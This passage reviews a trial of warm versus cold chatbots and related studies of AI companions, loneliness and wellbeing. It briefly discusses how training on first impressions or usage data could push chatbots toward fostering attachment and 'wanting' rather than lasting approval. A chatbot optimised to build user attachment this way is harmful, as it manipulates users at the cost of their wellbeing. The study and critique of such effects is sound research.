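Kirk et al. argue that the short-term preferences on which developers usually train chatbots systematically overstate long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The results for engagingness support this, since the lead of relationship-seeking chatbots was nearly three times as large after one session as after twenty.

The warm versions still ranked above the cold ones, so a developer choosing between them would have picked a warm one on either day. The overstatement matters when developers have to weigh warmth against something else in training, such as accuracy, because they may then favour warmth when ratings from a month later would not support that choice.

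It could also change how much warmth looks best. Take the invented coefficients 12, −4 and −8 for the dose-response curve, which peaks where its slope is zero:

$$12 - 8\lambda - 24\lambda^2 = 0$$

This gives a best dose of about 0.56. The gap between warm and cold shrank by seven points in the trial. To match that, the first coefficient has to fall from 12 to about 7.4, which lowers the best dose to about 0.41. The best dose falls because the model lets only the straight-line part of the curve change with time. The trial tested no dose between 0 and 0.5, so it is uncertain whether the real best dose moved in this way.

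Nobody in the trial trained one model on first-day ratings and another on twentieth-day ratings, so the effect on an actual product remains an inference. Participants also rated whole conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, while developers often collect preferences between individual replies. A judgement of a single reply seems likely to be an even worse guide to how users will feel about its style after a month.

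Kirk and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by the results for the cold versions, which show that people can grow to like a more functional chatbot. But these participants were paid to return. In the first version of their paper, the researchers acknowledged that such models might not hold the interest of real users, who can leave after a dull first day, before they come to like the chatbot.

Collecting feedback over a longer period would help only if developers chose the right measure. Ratings in the fourth week would favour warmth less than first impressions do, but return visits could favour it more, because people may come back out of attachment as well as enjoyment. If wanting grows while liking fades, a company that replaced first-day ratings with a month of usage data would be training its chatbot to increase wanting.

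## Wellbeing: the trial's result beside other experiments and surveys

Kirk and colleagues found no sign that growing attachment to a chatbot came with better health or less loneliness, which would have made the attachment less worrying. After four weeks, people with a warm chatbot had almost the same psychosocial health as people with a cold one. This result is precise, but it comes from comparing one kind of chatbot with another, and some studies that make other comparisons have found different results.

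### How the trial measured health

Participants filled in four standard questionnaires before the first conversation and again after four weeks:

- The PHQ-GAD-4 has two questions about depression and two about anxiety.
- The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has five statements about general wellbeing, such as feeling cheerful or waking up rested.
- The UCLA-8 has eight statements about loneliness, such as "I lack companionship".
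- The Lubben-6 asks how many relatives and friends a person has recently seen or heard from, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help.

Answers to many of these questions rise and fall together, so the team used factor analysis to group related answers and give each group a single score. Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing mostly formed one score, emotional health, while loneliness and social connections formed the other, social health. The team based the groups on answers from before the trial, then compared final scores after adjusting for each person's starting score.

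| Score | Warm minus cold versions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | −0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's scores differ from one another. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small, and both intervals exclude effects larger than half that. For emotional health, the interval excludes an average benefit or harm of more than 0.05 SD. For social health, it excludes an average harm of more than 0.02 SD and an average benefit of more than 0.10 SD. A benefit of 0.10 SD would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The trial was large enough to detect a modest average benefit of warmth if there had been one.

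The intervals don't exclude harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of one person in twenty by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would fall by 0.025 SD, well inside the interval.

A change in loneliness could also be missed because the main paper reports only the combined social health score. A warm chatbot might make someone feel less alone without changing how many relatives they speak to, and the questions about relatives and friends would then dilute the improvement in the combined score.

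### A lift in mood that faded

Participants also rated their mood immediately before and after conversations, on a grid that records how pleasant and how energetic a person feels. The warm versions left people 2.53 points more positive than the cold ones.

This advantage shrank over the month. The first version of the paper reported a slightly larger average advantage (2.89 points). In that version, the mood lift from warm conversations fell by 0.12 points a session and the lift from cold ones by 0.04. On those figures, the advantage fell from about 3.7 points at the first session to about 2.1 at the twentieth.

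Other experiments have also found that talking to a chatbot makes people feel better for a while. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more happiness after three five-minute conversations with a chatbot than others did after writing about the same topics in a journal. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The companion kept relieving loneliness when people had repeated conversations with it over a week.

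These results are compatible with the trial's. Heffner and De Freitas mostly measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while the PHQ-GAD-4 and WHO-5 cover the previous two weeks. Ten pleasant minutes a day may be too little to produce a detectable change in those scores.

### Emotional and political conversations

The chatbot's warmth made no difference to emotional health, but the topic of conversation made a small one. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 SD lower than people who had discussed politics.

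Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people in the single-exposure study to see whether emotional conversations had done harm or political ones had done good. The political group scored higher than people who had talked about politics just once, while the emotional group scored about the same as people who had had one emotional conversation. They interpret this to mean that people who discussed their problems missed out on a benefit but didn't get worse.

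The size of the political benefit is uncertain. The second version of the paper estimates it at 0.09 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. These numbers can't both be right, because the estimate should be near the middle of its interval. The first version gave the same interval with an estimate of 0.16, so the team probably changed the estimate and forgot to update the interval.

People chose which of the two studies to join, which is a more serious problem for the interpretation. If anyone who signs up for a month of paid daily conversations tends to improve by 0.09 SD, perhaps because of the routine or the income, then political talk would have had no effect and emotional talk would have done slight harm. Random assignment supports a difference between the topics' effects, but it doesn't show which group would have matched people who never talked to the chatbot.

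The gap is plausible. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found a similar one after a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. People who discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships had slightly lower wellbeing immediately afterwards than people who discussed their hobbies (by 0.09 on a combined score), but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Dwelling on a problem may lower people's mood for a while. Participants in the four-week trial dwelt on problems almost every weekday, so the gap at the end could partly reflect their most recent conversations rather than a lasting decline.

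### What a comparison between chatbots leaves out

Every participant in the trial talked to an AI, so if all five versions had made people slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, the comparison between warm and cold versions would have missed it. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, 4% of them daily, so for many people the trial added a little to their existing AI use.

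The sample represented the general public, most of whom have friends or family to talk to, so a chatbot had less loneliness to relieve. A null result among them is weak evidence about how a chatbot would affect someone who is isolated.

Participants in the trial also talked to the chatbots for only 100 to 200 minutes over a month, which some users of companion apps would exceed in a day. They were paid to talk on a schedule, whereas someone at home may turn to a chatbot when upset or instead of calling a friend.

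Kirk and colleagues think the most likely harm is that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the trial did not test it because participants used the chatbot so lightly. Kirk and colleagues also report no measure of what people gave up to talk to the chatbot. The closest measure is a set of questions about contact with friends and relatives.

### Experiments that assign people a chatbot

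Four other experiments measured loneliness or wellbeing after at least two weeks, but their comparison groups did very different things. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025) gave everyone a chatbot, as in the steering trial, but varied its voice and the kind of conversation. Luettgau and colleagues used hobby conversations as their comparison. Guingrich and Graziano (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. Li's University of British Columbia thesis (*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 2025) compared a chatbot with both a human partner and a diary.

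| Experiment | People | Length | Groups | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | four weeks | text or one of two voices; personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation | no significant effect of the assigned version |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | one conversation, follow-up after 2 to 3 weeks | personal advice or hobbies | no difference in wellbeing |
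| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika or word games | no overall effect on loneliness or social health |
| Li | 296 first-semester students | two weeks | chatbot, another student or one-sentence diary | loneliness fell only with a human partner |

None of these experiments found a lasting benefit from the chatbot, but they are not equally informative. Guingrich and Graziano had about 90 people in each group and Li about 100, so either could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Luettgau and colleagues had far more people, but their study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI.

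Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. Their randomised comparisons, which don't have this problem, showed no effect.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm to individuals. They counted how many people moved from below to above the usual screening threshold for depression or anxiety, and how many had symptoms that clearly worsened. About 6% to 8% did in each condition, with no detectable difference between personal advice and hobbies. There was no group without a conversation, so we can't tell whether that rate is just the normal fluctuation in people's answers. The absence of any benefit is more striking because about three quarters of those who received personal advice reported following it.

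Guingrich and Graziano's trial used Replika, which is closer to what people mean by an AI companion than the steered Llama was. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), participants who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with people. This pattern did not appear among participants who played word games. The finding is a correlation within the chatbot group, and the effects are self-reported.

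Li's trial is the most useful for judging whether a pleasant chatbot relieves loneliness, because it measured mood and loneliness in the same students. Her team designed the chatbot, "Sam", to listen, validate feelings and check in. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students who talked to Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote in a diary, but were no less lonely after two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media.

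Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students showed more empathy towards human partners than towards Sam. A simpler explanation is that another student can become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started, and that a third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial may partly have measured the benefit of meeting someone new in the first term of university.

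### An experiment that takes AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the opposite experiment, in which people gave up AI. They recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI in return for $40 a week. Half had to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT histories for violations.

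Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). People in that group also had more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and felt more social support (0.10 SD). In a survey two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, although almost 30% of the original participants did not answer it. Mood and broader wellbeing did not detectably change during the two weeks. In the later survey, people in the two-week group felt more competent and more autonomous (0.18 SD each), but their mood and the other measures of wellbeing still did not differ detectably.

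Most participants did not use ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84%, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests people would otherwise make of each other. In 7.7% of written comments, participants described turning to people for help or conversation they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

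This is the best experimental evidence for displacement, but it is not strong. The p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to socialise more or deliberately done so. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. If those who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make two weeks without AI look better than it was. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data for dropout, which is reassuring if the characteristics they measured explain who left.

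The amount people used AI each day made no difference to the effect of stopping. This fits the displacement theory badly, because if AI takes time and conversation away from other people, the heaviest daily users should benefit most from stopping. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, which is possible, but they checked two measures of use and only one fitted this explanation.

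### People who choose AI companions

Surveys of existing users report more negative results than most of the experiments. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with invented personas. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). The researchers identified companionship use from people's stated main reason for using the chatbots, how they described the relationship, and what they talked about.

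More intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, but using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, especially when that use was intensive. People with fewer offline connections were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, so at least some of the association with lower wellbeing probably reflects who seeks out a companion, though comparing different users at one moment can't show how much.

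In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users twice. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, and reduced contact with people statistically accounted for the link. This makes it more plausible that chatbots displace human contact for people who use them as companions. But a third event, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could also explain the result if it reduced a person's human contact, made them unhappy and led them to use a chatbot.

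Dunigan Folk, who worked with Li on the student trial, has also studied how loneliness and AI companionship predict each other over time. He told 404 Media that each seems to influence the other, but for much the same reason he cautioned against calling this a "spiral".

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from when researchers measure the effect. De Freitas and colleagues found a chatbot about as good as a person at relieving loneliness in the moment, while Li found a chatbot clearly worse than a person after two weeks. Both can be true, because an acquaintance can become a friend over time, but Sam, the chatbot in Li's study, had no more to offer after two weeks than on the first day.

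The length of the experiments explains less. Li and Zhao both detected changes in loneliness within two weeks, so the steering trial's four weeks were long enough to detect some change. They may have been too short to detect harms that build up slowly as people let friendships lapse.

The steering trial and Zhao's probably found different results mainly because their comparison groups differed. If a cold chatbot takes as much time away from other people as a warm one, a trial that compares the two will find no difference, even if both make people lonelier. Zhao and colleagues removed AI altogether from people who used it routinely. Their participants also gave up far more than ten minutes of conversation, so a loneliness effect in their study doesn't imply that ten minutes a day would cause one.

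Who took part matters most for the surveys, whose users had chosen chatbots for companionship, but it matters for the experiments too. The students in Li's trial were not very lonely to begin with, and Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. The benefits of human contact in both Li's trial and Zhao's depended on having someone else to talk to, and a housebound person who gives up a chatbot may have no colleague or relative to talk to instead.
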